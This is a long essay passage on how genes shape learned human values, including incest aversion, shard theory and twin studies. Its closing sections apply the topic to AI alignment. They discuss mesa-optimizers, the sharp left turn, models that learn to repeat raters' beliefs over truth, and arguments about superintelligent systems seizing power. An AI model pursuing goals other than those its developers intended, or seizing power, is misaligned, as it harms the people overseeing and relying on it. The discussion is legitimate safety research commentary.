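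Bloom also points out that Curry and colleagues make no specific claims about which parts of morality are innate. They describe it as a mixture of instincts, intuitions, inventions and institutions, and universal approval would be compatible with any mixture. Prinz notes that most cultures have fire, weapons and clothing, and presumably nobody thinks these are innate. People everywhere face similar problems and are clever enough to find similar solutions. As an invented example, if the chance of finding no society against cooperation is 95 per cent when approval of it is innate, and 90 per cent when each society has to work it out, then finding none favours innateness by a factor of only about 1.06 (95/90).

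In a reply to Bloom, Curry and colleagues say that their theory makes predictions about innateness only with the added assumption that evolved machinery underlies part of moral thought. The predictions that the seven kinds of value are partly heritable and that they depend on different brain structures might be informative. A larger survey would not help much to show whether the values are innate. The University of Oxford's *About the Lab* lists a 2024 study by Alfano, Cheong and Curry that used machine reading to cover 256 societies. More societies mean more chances to find an exception, but helping relatives and returning favours are still useful in nearly all of them. People have reason to approve of useful behaviour whether or not they were born inclined to. Cases where a behaviour has stopped being useful would be more informative. For example, people who can rely on the police no longer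 need revenge to protect their families, and it would be worth knowing whether their children still want revenge when nobody has taught them to.

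## How genes could steer values that are learned

Children have to learn who their brothers are. If the Westermarck effect is real, genes a child had before seeing anyone still help to produce a later sexual aversion to a particular brother. The same puzzle arises for every value that concerns something people have to learn about, such as cheating, their family or death. Selection can favour people who care about these things, but genes act only by affecting how cells grow and signal, so some process must connect those effects to what people care about.

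### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that the most obvious route is closed. Suppose someone explains the fear of death by an inherited circuit that detects thoughts of death and then produces fear. Turner thinks genes can't build such a circuit, for these reasons:

1. Death is a learned concept. Children form it from experience and from what people tell them.
2. Learned concepts are probably in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and the fine wiring of the cortex is probably close to random at first.
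3. The neurons that come to represent death therefore differ from person to person, and genes don't determine which ones they will be.
4. An inherited circuit needs a connection to something at a predictable place. It can't have one to neurons whose role is settled only years later.
5. So no inherited circuit detects thoughts of death and attaches fear to them.

The argument also applies to thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner, and about someone's higher status. It does not apply to the senses. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in the same place in everyone, so genes could connect them to a rough detector for baby-like faces, and connect the detector to a reward. Genes can also influence which brain regions connect to each other and how readily each one learns. Turner thinks most human values come from learning under these inherited conditions. He accepts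 that genes help shape the whole adult brain, and that selection has made people care more about their own group. He denies only that selection did this through circuits that detect abstract thoughts.

Turner was thinking about AI developers, who can't tell before training where a network will represent trees. He concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

- The access problem has a solution that human development uses and AI developers could use too.
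- Human development solves the problem in a way that AI developers can't copy.
- Inherited circuits don't reach most of the concepts that matter to people.

He thinks the third is the most likely. At first he gave a less than 4 per cent chance that people inherit a circuit that checks whether they are thinking about other people. After talking with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought at about 8 per cent. He lowered this to 3 per cent in August 2022, partly because of an old dispute over whether chicks' pecking is innate. Konrad Lorenz had said it was, but in the 1950s Daniel Lehrman objected that it develops out of movements the chick makes inside the egg.

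The chick example is a good reason to be careful with the word "innate", but it has little to do with access to concepts, since pecking doesn't require any. The percentages are personal judgements that nobody could calculate from data. The three options also don't exclude each other, since human development might provide access to a few concepts but not the rest.

### How much of the cortex is learned

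Turner's second and third premises are claims about the brain, and experiments have produced evidence for and against them. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported that they had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles sound. As adults, when light triggered signals along this route, the ferrets responded as if they saw it. A region that usually learns to process sound can evidently learn to process visual signals, at least to some extent.

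Monkeys and humans normally have patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces, in much the same places in each individual. Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and reported in 2017 that they did not develop these patches. The monkeys did develop patches for hands, and looked at hands more than normal monkeys do. So experience is needed for the face patches to form.

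However, the place in the brain where concepts form may be partly inherited. Turner argued that a circuit could not rely on the usual location of the concept of a person, because people born blind care about others even though their brains are organised so differently. In 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues asked people who had been blind from birth to explore models of faces by touch. The activity appeared in roughly the region where sighted people respond to the sight of a face, which considerably weakens Turner's example.

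It weakens his conclusion less. Even a small patch of cortex contains millions of neurons, and the same patch responds to many faces. A connection to the right patch might be enough to attach a feeling to faces in general, but not to a brother's face in particular.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller points out that twin and gene-expression studies find genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex. Defenders of the learning view mostly accept this. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the large-scale wiring map of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, and that only the local detail starts out random. In his view, the map biases each region towards learning certain kinds of pattern, but the region still has to learn them.

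Some writers argue instead from how little information the genome contains. It has about 3 billion letters of DNA, each one of four possible letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or about 17,000 for every bit, so genes can't specify each connection separately. But a short set of instructions can produce a large structure, and a circuit that attached fear to one concept would need only a small share of the genome's information. The calculation shows that most of the detail in the brain must come from repetition, chance or learning, but not that any particular value does.

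Evidence from perception is also mixed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues compared how people in 16 societies saw it. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, whereas San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled. Many people took this as proof that even basic vision depends on culture, perhaps on growing up around buildings with square corners. But in 2015 Tapan Gandhi and colleagues found that Indian children were susceptible to the illusion immediately after surgery gave them sight, before they could have learned much about corners.

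### Finding a concept without knowing where it is

The fourth premise is the most open to attack. Genes don't need to specify in advance where a concept will be if a circuit can form connections later, with whichever neurons are active at the right moments. Ordinary conditioning works this way. A child who burns her hand on a stove becomes wary of stoves because learning connects her innate pain response to her concept of a stove, even though no gene could have specified where in her brain that concept would be.

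One critic of Turner's argument suggested that genes could pick out even the concept of death using rough examples. Death follows severe illness, looks like dreamless sleep, and leaves an animal unable to do anything. A built-in process that strengthened its connections with neurons active in all these situations would probably end up connected to the concept of death, wherever in the brain that concept had formed. Turner replied that many of these clues are themselves concepts that genes can't access. Quintin Pope, who worked with him, argued that people's concepts, including that of death, vary too much for rough examples to pick them out. He added that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't a long sleep, whereas if the aversion were built in, they should acquire it as soon as they grasped the concept.

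Pope seems right about death, since people have plenty of reason to fear it once they know what they would lose. But the critic's general point still holds. The access problem becomes the problem of finding a *teaching signal*, a built-in signal that is active often enough when the person is thinking about the right thing. Three of the rival accounts are mainly proposals about where such signals come from.

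### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, thinks evolution has solved the access problem many times. In what he calls *proxy matching*, genes specify a crude detector that responds to roughly the right things during a critical period of early life. The detector trains a more sophisticated circuit in the cortex, which gradually takes over. The detector can be much simpler than the circuit it trains because it only has to distinguish the right target from the alternatives present at the time.

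Imprinting is Cannell's clearest example. A chick at first follows any large moving thing, but once the learned circuit has taken over, it can tell its mother from every other hen. Cannell extends the idea to emotions and suggests that jealousy takes two steps. Attraction first fixes attention on a particular person. Built-in detectors for smiles, gaze and tone of voice then help the brain learn what it looks like when that person is attracted to somebody else.

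Turner replied that imprinting starts from something the chick can see, so it poses no access problem. He couldn't think of a crude detector for being cheated that would explain why people care so reliably about punishing cheats. Cannell conceded that his mechanism is only "reasonably reliable", and that it needs a fairly normal early environment. He regards its failures as evidence for it. For example, people get angry at jammed printers, as one might expect if a crude detector had trained the response.

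These two positions are closer than they sound in the exchange, since both start from a crude inherited signal and leave the rest to learning. In one, the signal marks a learned concept, and the person then cares about whatever the concept covers. In the other, the signal is just a reward, and the concept develops because it helps the person get more of that reward. Imprinting is compatible with both mechanisms, and both could operate in the same brain.

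### Signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, thinks Turner overlooked how much control machinery existed before the cortex. Creatures without neurons find food and avoid danger, and a growing embryo corrects errors in its own development. He argues that when brains evolved the ability to learn to predict the world, they had to work with these older systems, and did so largely through *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal state.

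Hunger is the simplest case. Older circuits register that the body needs food and produce the feeling of hunger. In Kulveit's account, the newer brain has a fixed expectation of not being hungry and acts to make it come true. It learns about bread, shops and money because they help it avoid hunger. Fear would work similarly. A stranger with a knife sets off a pounding heart and a rush of adrenaline, and the brain learns to predict this reaction and to avoid what causes it. The brain forms its concept of a dangerous stranger partly to predict the body's reaction, so the concept and the reaction are connected from the start.

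Turner agreed that he should have discussed this possibility, but he asked how anyone knows that genes reach abstract concepts in this way, and he didn't see how it would make love for one's family easier to explain. For example, the brain's older circuits evolved before kitchen knives existed, so the heart must pound at the knife because the person has already recognised it as dangerous. Something has to connect that learned recognition to the body. Bodily signals are a plausible teaching signal for anything that hurts, feeds or warms people, but they don't explain most social values until someone explains what the body is reacting to.

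### Byrnes's two-part brain

Byrnes offers a more detailed proposal, which divides the brain into a learning part, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part starts out mostly random and learns throughout life. The steering part contains specific inherited circuits, including those that produce rewards. In *Two subsystems*, he uses this division to explain why squirrels and people each learn to do things that are useful for them, although their learning methods are similar. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related proposal from 2016, in which evolution built many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex.

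There is good evidence that the hypothalamus contains circuits for specific social behaviours, at least in mice. In 2014, Zheng Wu and colleagues identified a group of neurons there that parents need in order to care for their pups. Virgin males usually attack pups, but when the researchers switched these neurons on, the males groomed the pups instead.

Byrnes's answer to the access problem is a component of the learning part that he calls a *short-term predictor*. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he explains it with spiders:

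1. A detector in the brainstem responds to something small that skitters. It is crude, so it also reacts to centipedes and misses a spider that sits still.
2. The detector causes a jolt of alarm and pulls attention to the spider, which interrupts whatever the person was daydreaming about.
3. The predictor, a small group of neurons often in the striatum or amygdala, learns which patterns in the cortex accompany the jolt. It learns only while the person attends to what is in front of them.
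4. Later, the words "there's a spider behind you" activate similar patterns in the cortex, and the predictor sets off the jolt by itself.

The last step matters because people would soon learn the wrong thing if the reward depended only on the detector. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes someone who sees a spider and closes their eyes. If the unpleasant feeling stopped when the spider was out of sight, they would learn that unseen spiders are nothing to worry about. The predictor keeps the feeling going, so they continue to treat the hidden spider as bad.

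Byrnes explains empathy with the same components. The sight of a face or the sound of a voice activates an inherited signal that another person is present. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings. If the cortex represents distress at that moment, the distress is probably the other person's, and the steering part treats it that way. Their distress is then unpleasant if one regards them as a friend, and pleasant if one regards them as an enemy.

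This gives rise to what Byrnes calls *sympathy reward*, which makes people want their friends to be happy. He thinks the wish for approval comes from the same circuit, through what he calls *approval reward*. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. If they are pleased, it is often with us, so we learn to want others to think well of us. With enemies, the corresponding rewards make people want to see them suffer and to provoke them.

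Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but he describes the social circuits as speculative and oversimplified. He doesn't know where the signal for another person is, but his best guess is a part of the hypothalamus close to the neurons that Wu's team studied. The 2026 version of his paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still presents the whole account as a sketch.

Approval reward would help explain why people follow moral rules they had no part in making, but it is less clear that it explains why they punish others. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader argued that the wish for approval can keep punishment going once a group admires it, but something else must have started it. This is much like Wolf's moralization problem. Sympathy with victims could explain the first punishments of harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing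 the wrong clothes.

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner developed *shard theory* in 2022, drawing on many of Byrnes's ideas. They hold that a person's values consist of many shards, which are learned habits of thought and action. Each shard becomes active in particular situations and was built up by rewards the person received in similar ones.

When a baby gets juice in her mouth, the sweetness is rewarding, and whatever she was doing just before becomes more likely the next time she sees juice. As she learns more about the world, the habit comes to include crawling round a corner to where the juice was, and later asking for it. By then, she wants juice in situations unlike the first one. Because the reward strengthened a habit of going after juice, she wants juice rather than the sweetness signals in her brain for their own sake.

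Most shards are simple, and Pope and Turner compare them to thermostats. Complicated values arise when many shards influence the same decision. Someone might help an injured man on the pavement but ignore a charity's letter about a thousand others because seeing the man activates a strong habit that the letter doesn't.

Byrnes complains that Pope and Turner use the word "values" for what he would call desires. He thinks it would take perhaps thousands of lines of code to describe the inherited rewards, but millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes. If someone likes a certain river, the causes may include a taste for water and trees that genes contributed to, and her first kiss on its bank. Pope and Turner call the inherited rewards "crude", a word Byrnes wouldn't use. This seems to be the main difference between them. The more specific the inherited rewards are, the more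 of human morality they can explain without culture.

### A girl and her brother

A girl who grows up with a brother two years older never saw their mother nurse him as a newborn, so if her feelings toward him depend on a cue, it is probably their years together. It is useful to compare him with an adopted brother who joined the family as a baby, and with a full brother she first meets when she is thirty.

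All the accounts have more trouble explaining how genes could steer responses to brothers than to spiders. Spiders have a distinctive appearance that an inherited detector in the eye or brainstem could respond to, but a brother looks like any other boy. To pick him out, the inherited machinery needs a record of the past, such as the fact that he has been around for ten years. The kinship index has the same problem, because it needs a separate value for each person, and the brain has to learn to recognise each of them.

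One suggestion in reply to Turner was that genes could build a face detector and a store for the faces it registers most often in early childhood. They could also mark the faces of people with a certain smell. Turner accepted that genes might do this, but said it wouldn't locate the learned concept of family. The Westermarck effect doesn't require locating that concept, however, because the aversion is supposed to attach to particular people, and a record of familiar faces or smells would be enough to pick them out.

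Cannell mentions the effect briefly. He thinks older circuits identify the people who were most familiar in childhood and switch off attraction to them. He also suggests that the brain could estimate kinship from how much cortex it uses to represent a person, since we know most about the people we live with. The table's predictions for the other accounts are inferences from their general claims.

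| Account | What happens as she grows up | Adopted brother | Brother first met at thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's constraint | Some sensory cue, such as a familiar face or smell, reduces attraction | Same aversion | None from this source |
| Proxy matching | A crude familiarity detector trains a lasting response to him | Same aversion, even after she learns he was adopted | None, because the critical period is over |
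| Signals from the body | Her body reacts in some way to him, and she learns to avoid what brings the reaction on | Same if the reaction is to familiarity, weaker if it is to the smell of kin | None if it is to familiarity, some if it is to the smell of kin |
| Byrnes's two-part brain | A built-in signal marks him, and a predictor learns what goes with it | Same aversion, and the same sympathy | Little, though the word "brother" and fear of disapproval may cause some |
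| Shard theory | She forms many habits around him, none of them sexual, and perhaps absorbs a rule | Same if the family treats him as a brother | Nothing specific to him, but habits tied to the word "brother" apply once she knows |

The accounts mostly agree about both brothers, so tests that distinguish a response to cues from a response to kinship itself can't tell the accounts apart, though other observations might. If proxy matching is right, the aversion should survive long separations in adulthood. It doesn't in Damaraland mole-rats, which mate with a sibling after five weeks apart. Shard theory most naturally predicts indifference where nobody has taught a taboo, and strong disgust only where somebody has. Shor and Simchai found roughly this pattern in their kibbutz interviews, but Ellis expected the same pattern from simple habit.

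Byrnes's social rewards explain why the girl is kind to her brother but not why she isn't attracted to him, so his account is incomplete here. He thinks lust has a separate circuit. If that circuit includes a signal for childhood companions, his predictor could extend the aversion from one person to a category, a step the other accounts leave unexplained.

To see how, suppose the signal is 1 when she is with her brother and 0 when she is with other boys, and the predictor learns by adding up a weight for each active concept.

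- With her brother, "boy" + "brother" must equal 1.
- With classmates, "boy" alone must equal 0.
- So "boy" gets a weight of 0 and "brother" a weight of 1.

The word "brother" can now produce some aversion by itself, even when she hears about a brother and sister in another family. That would explain how the aversion extends from companions to siblings and from one's own conduct to other people's, two steps that Westermarck left unexplained. It would also explain why the thought of sex with her brother repels her when he isn't in the room.

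But the result depends on the household. If three unrelated foster boys also live with the family and set off the signal, then "boy" + "housemate" must equal 1 for them, and "boy" + "housemate" + "brother" must equal 1 for her brother. The only solution gives "housemate" a weight of 1 and "brother" a weight of 0. Women who grew up with foster boys as well as a brother should therefore react less to sibling incest among strangers, and more to sex between housemates, than women who grew up with a brother alone. Nobody seems to have tested this. The calculation also assumes that she already has the word "brother" and that it applies only to him. Otherwise, the predictor might put the weight on his name, which wouldn't produce a general rule.

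### What twin studies show about values

Miller objects that shard theory is close to the *blank slate* view that people inherit a few simple likes and learn everything else. His main evidence is that values are *heritable*, meaning that genetic differences between people account for part of the differences in their values.

Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. In the simplest model, the correlation between identical twins is *h* + *c*, where *h* is heritability and *c* is the share of the variation that comes from growing up in the same family. The correlation between fraternal twins is *h*/2 + *c*. Subtracting one from the other gives

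*h* = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation).

If identical twins' political attitudes correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4 (invented figures), heritability would be 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, or 40 per cent of the variation in attitudes. The shared family environment would account for 20 per cent, and experiences the twins don't share, together with measurement error, would account for the remaining 40 per cent.

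Miller reports that political values and the five main personality traits are each about 40 per cent heritable. He also lists heritable differences in religious belief, moral intuitions, sexual jealousy and attitudes to dishonesty. The largest survey he cites, a 2015 meta-analysis by Tinca Polderman and colleagues, covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Miller describes the effect of the shared family as typically negligible, but Polderman found a small average effect of about 17 per cent. Animal behaviour is also heritable, with an average of 24 per cent across 476 estimates for many species.

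He also argues that the way heritability changes with age does not fit shard theory. If genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people age, but it often rises. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.

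Pope and Turner were surprised to be called blank-slate theorists. Pope expected genes to explain roughly half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Their claim was about *how* genes influence values, which heritability doesn't measure. For example, a 2012 study that Miller co-wrote found that talking and texting on mobile phones are heritable. Selection can't have built a circuit for text messages. Presumably genes affect how much people enjoy company, and those who enjoy it more send more messages.

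Political values could work the same way. Byrnes imagines a girl whose inherited rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who has a sheltered childhood and never hears any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more books until she comes across such ideas and likes them. Her genes influence her politics more at forty than at ten because she has had time to find what suits her. Byrnes also expects the rewards to change with age, as sexual ones do at puberty. So a rise in heritability with age isn't evidence against the idea that people learn values from inherited rewards.

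One inherited difference could also affect many values at once. In a discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak approval and sympathy rewards. If he is right, genes that weakened those rewards would show up in twin studies as heritable dishonesty, cruelty and indifference to rules, even though none of those genes would be specific to lying or rules.

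Heritability has two further limits. Twin studies usually compare people within one society, so they reveal little about how its culture affects everyone. If a whole country became more tolerant of divorce, the heritability of that tolerance might not change. Heritability can also be low for a trait that hardly varies, even if genes produce it. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, and most people with fewer lost the others in accidents. Similarly, if nearly everyone is averse to sex with a sibling, twin studies can't show whether the aversion is inherited.

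### Whether the argument proves too much

Miller's second objection doesn't depend on twins. Genes build spines, even though nobody can trace the design of a finished spine back to the genes. Selection keeps variants that happen to work, however complicated the path from gene to trait. So the fact that we can't imagine how genes would produce a fear of death isn't evidence that they don't.

This misreads Turner, who was asking how the trait develops in one person after selection has favoured it. A spine grows in much the same position in everyone, and so, more or less, does a blink reflex, which babies have at birth. Babies have no fear of death or desire for banknotes, so these must develop in a way that depends on experience, and Turner's argument limits the possible ways.

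But Miller is right that a trait can depend on experience and still be an adaptation. Lungs need air to grow properly, yet we don't say that they learn their structure from it. Genes can leave out any information that the environment has supplied in every generation. The Westermarck effect would be a good example, since children normally grew up with their siblings. Even if a value is learned, we can still ask whether people evolved to learn it.

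Miller adds that animals reliably respond to predators, mates and kin, so the details of brain development can't have restricted evolution very much. Turner replies by imagining frogs that learn to recognise a deadly undercurrent, which has no look, sound or smell for an inherited detector to respond to. Selection might never make the frogs afraid of it. Biologists would see that the frogs were well adapted in a hundred other ways, and would have no reason to notice this one failure. We would therefore see the successes Miller lists whether or not brain development imposed such a limit.

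A better test would be to look for a genetic variant that changes one abstract value, such as a person's attitude to power, and nothing else. Finding one would suggest that genes have fine control over concepts, whatever the mechanism. So far, geneticists have mostly found thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect on many traits. This is only weak evidence that genes work through general settings and rewards, because height shows the same pattern even though bone growth involves no concepts.

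## What the human case implies for the training of AI systems

Genes influence people's values through rewards, cues and general settings, and experience supplies the rest. AI developers are in a similar position, since they choose the data and the reward but don't write the resulting dispositions by hand. Several writers have therefore used human evolution to predict what trained systems will value. Their predictions depend on which parts of the human case they compare with which parts of AI training.

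### Two ways to draw the comparison

One analogy between humans and AI systems treats natural selection as the training process and a person as the trained model. The other treats learning within a lifetime as the training process and the genome as the code and reward function that developers write.

| In AI training | Evolution as training | A lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Natural selection over many generations | Learning in one brain |
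| Trained model | A person with inherited dispositions | An adult with learned values |
| Developers' code and reward | No close counterpart | The genome |
| Training objective | Fitness | Inherited rewards, such as the pleasure of approval |
| Cue that went with success in training | Growing up together, which went with kinship | Telling the truth, which won praise at home |
| Changed environment | A children's home | A workplace where flattery wins praise |

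A woman from the children's home avoids the men she grew up with, although this does nothing for her fitness. A woman who learned at home to value honesty keeps telling the truth at work, although flattery would now win her more approval. Both dispositions have outlived the conditions that produced them, but the honest woman's parents would be delighted, because they praised her for telling the truth in order to raise an honest daughter, not one who pursues praise.

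Developers are often in the parents' position. They reward answers that human raters like, but they would be glad if the model stayed honest with a user who preferred flattery. A gap between what a system values and what its training rewarded can therefore be good or bad, depending on whether the system's values or the rewarded behaviour is closer to what the developers wanted.

A reader commenting on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* prefers to compare AI training to learning within a human lifetime rather than to evolution, because the mechanisms are more alike. Brains and language models both start out random in much of their detail, learn by prediction and reinforcement, and take in a lot of language. The reader also thinks experiments on language models are better evidence than either analogy, which seems right.

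Comparing AI training to learning within a human lifetime also gives reasons for concern. Some people whose parents praised honesty become liars, and drugs trigger reward without any of the behaviour it evolved to encourage. Natural selection also shaped the inherited human rewards over millions of years, whereas developers have had a few years to design rewards for AI systems.

### The argument from evolution

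Evan Hubinger and four other AI researchers gave the argument its best-known form in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They considered the possibility that training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Such a network, which they call a mesa-optimizer, might have a different goal from the one used to score it in training. Humans are one of their examples. Selection for fitness produced brains that make plans, but those plans are mostly about things like food, comfort and love.

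They also suggest why evolution would favour a stand-in goal, such as avoiding pain. A baby that cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out how a stubbed toe affected its chances of having descendants, whereas one that disliked pain could pull its foot away at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the current case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* summarises the argument as follows. Evolution optimised people for reproductive fitness alone, yet they are happy to use condoms, so there is no reason to expect training a language model to go any better. Years earlier, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why selection didn't produce creatures that care only about fitness, and so never use birth control or eat sweets that harm their health.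 Part of his answer is that selection responds only to consequences that have actually happened, so it couldn't adapt people to sweet shops before sweet shops existed.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for fitness.
2. It produced creatures that value other things.
3. Training an AI system is selection of a similar kind.
4. So a trained system may value something other than its training objective.

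*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to premise 1 because evolution isn't a person and has no goals. The post also fixes the premise by treating fitness like a *loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces. *Gradient descent*, the usual way of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce that error, has no goals either. The objection is therefore a reason to reword the premise, but it doesn't refute the argument.

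Premise 2 is more controversial. According to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, evolution has largely succeeded in getting humans to do what it selects for. There are now more than eight billion humans, a remarkable number for a large ape. A pessimistic character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, counters that industrial life has weakened the link between parental love and fitness. Parents who want the best for their children may have one child and pay for a good education, whereas a fitness-maximizer would have had six. In more than half of the world's countries, women now have too few children to replace the population.

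These writers are partly talking about different things. Premise 2 is plainly true of people's motives, since hardly anyone aims at fitness. But it doesn't cover results, and for most of human history people who cared about other things left plenty of descendants anyway. Safety depends on results, so the argument also has to assume that conditions will change enough that a system's motives stop producing the results its developers want. Humans changed their own conditions through inventions such as modern contraception, which spread in about three generations, far too fast for selection to respond. A very capable AI system might also change its circumstances faster than its developers could retrain it.

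Parental love, however, has survived these changes fairly well. People with access to contraception still care for their children, and some go through years of fertility treatment to have one. If we judge by the disposition that selection produced rather than by fitness, the human case is some evidence that a disposition can persist in a very different environment.

### Whether training is selection of a similar kind

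Quintin Pope's objections concern premise 3. Selection acts on genomes, not directly on what people have learned to value. If a woman learns to value honesty, her children don't inherit that value through her genes. Selection can only favour genes that make them a little more likely to learn it too. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that hold a model's dispositions.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that the genome passes on very little of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Together, the animals of one generation go through billions of learning steps. When they die, all of that learning is lost, and some traits become slightly more common. In AI training, by contrast, each step starts from the parameters that the previous step left.

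Pope was writing there about abilities, not values. The *sharp left turn* is the idea that an AI system's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to carry over. People who expect this cite how quickly human civilisation outran genetic evolution. Pope replies that civilisation took off because people became able to pass on what they had learned, which removed a bottleneck that evolution had and AI training does not.

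*We Don't Understand What Happened with Culture Enough* calls part of Quintin Pope's account of human history misleading. Some other animals also pass on what they learn. Young chimpanzees pick up nut-cracking from their mothers, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults, so the ability to pass things on can't be the whole explanation. Another reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether. That is fair, but an episode whose cause we know is evidence about AI only to the extent that the same cause operates in AI.

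Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has pointed out several differences between evolution and machine learning that could explain the human result without implying much about AI. One, which is close to Pope's, is that evolution selected genomes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith suggests that evolution would resemble machine learning more closely if it had selected whole brains. Suppose somebody could copy adult brains with everything they had learned, alter each copy slightly, and keep the copies that left the most descendants. Such brains might come to value descendants directly, since many adults already have the concept. But if loving one's children was the best way to leave descendants, a brain that loved its children would do just as well as one that calculated its fitness.

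Evolution and AI training also differ in the amount of selection. If half of each generation leaves no descendants, selection can halve the range of possibilities about once per generation. That allows about 10,000 halvings in 250,000 years, which have to cover every human trait. In Carlsmith's toy example for AI, for every goal that is safe in a certain respect, there are 2¹⁰⁰ that are not. If each training step halves the possibilities, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds, and he has heard that training a very large model may take more than a million steps. He also notes that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

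However, strong selection helps only if the score tracks what the developers want. A model that tells the truth and one that says whatever the raters believe will get the same score if the raters are right about every question in training, and no amount of further training will reliably favour the truthful one. If the raters are wrong about one question in a thousand, the truthful model scores lower on those questions, so more training favours the model that repeats the raters' beliefs.

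Natural selection had a milder version of this problem in ancestral camps, where an aversion to companions worked almost as well as an aversion to siblings would have.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes breeding as an intermediate case between evolution and training. Like a developer, a breeder has a result in mind and can reject animals that don't show it. This gives some reason for optimism, since most dogs are safe with people, but breeding doesn't remove the reliance on cues. Farmers bred border collies to herd sheep, and some also try to herd children, cyclists and cars.

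### How much follows about AI

Suppose that premise 3 is close enough to the truth. The conclusion is still only that trained systems *may* value something other than their objective. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for much more. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of the book's central argument, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

- Current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high scores in training.
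- What such systems want most is a world that humans would find basically worthless.
- Superintelligent systems with such drives could take over the world and get what they want.
- So if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, that is what will happen.

The comparison with evolution mainly supports the claim about strange drives. Carlsmith doubts that claim, partly because selection could never have made people want inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives), a concept no human had until recently. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" during pretraining, before developers try to make it honest or helpful. Carlsmith acknowledges that understanding a concept isn't the same as caring about it, but he thinks this understanding makes human-like motives more likely.

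He also complains that people worried about AI count each case of bizarre behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many cases of good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. He expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the situations that matter most are of a different kind. They would have a point, because good behaviour from an AI system while people can switch it off doesn't show what it would do if they couldn't.

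Carlsmith's main reply accepts that the drives may be strange. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, and they can still be reliable enough to use. In his view, an AI system doesn't need values so perfect that people could safely let it run the universe. It needs to follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power in the situations it actually meets. This lowers the standard a great deal, although he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in systems smarter than people. (Carlsmith wrote this shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, and says he was speaking only for himself.)

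### What incest aversion adds

Contraception shows what happens when people lack the concept that selection would have needed. With incest, people had a concept close to the target, since they probably knew what a brother was long before anyone wrote a law about marriage. The incest taboo is therefore a rough test of whether having such a concept helps.

If the Westermarck effect is real, the aversion itself fits the argument from evolution. It relies on a cue for kinship, growing up together, which misfires when the children are unrelated. This example is more precise than contraception because we can name the cue and say in which settings it stops working. But the human rule against incest names siblings, so it is closer to the target than the cue is. The table compares the aversion and the rule with a third standard, which is whether the couple's children would face an unusually high risk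 of inherited disease.

| Couple | Would they feel the aversion? | Does a rule about siblings forbid it? | Unusually high risk to children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings raised together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated people raised together | Yes | No | No |
| Siblings raised apart | No | Yes | Yes |
| Siblings raised together who can't have children | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrelated carriers of the same serious recessive disease | No | No | Yes |

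The rule matches the risk in three of these cases and the aversion in only one. Most of these cases are unusual, picked to show where the rule, the risk and the aversion differ; in an ordinary family, all three agree. Even so, the rule doesn't match the harm exactly. It still covers Julie and Mark, the siblings in Haidt's story who used two forms of contraception, and it ignores unrelated carriers of the same recessive condition. People who understand the harm can try to prevent it directly. Dor Yeshorim, a screening programme in Orthodox Jewish communities, tests young people for Tay–Sachs disease and other recessive conditions and advises two carriers of the same condition not to marry.

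What AI developers should conclude depends on where the rule came from.

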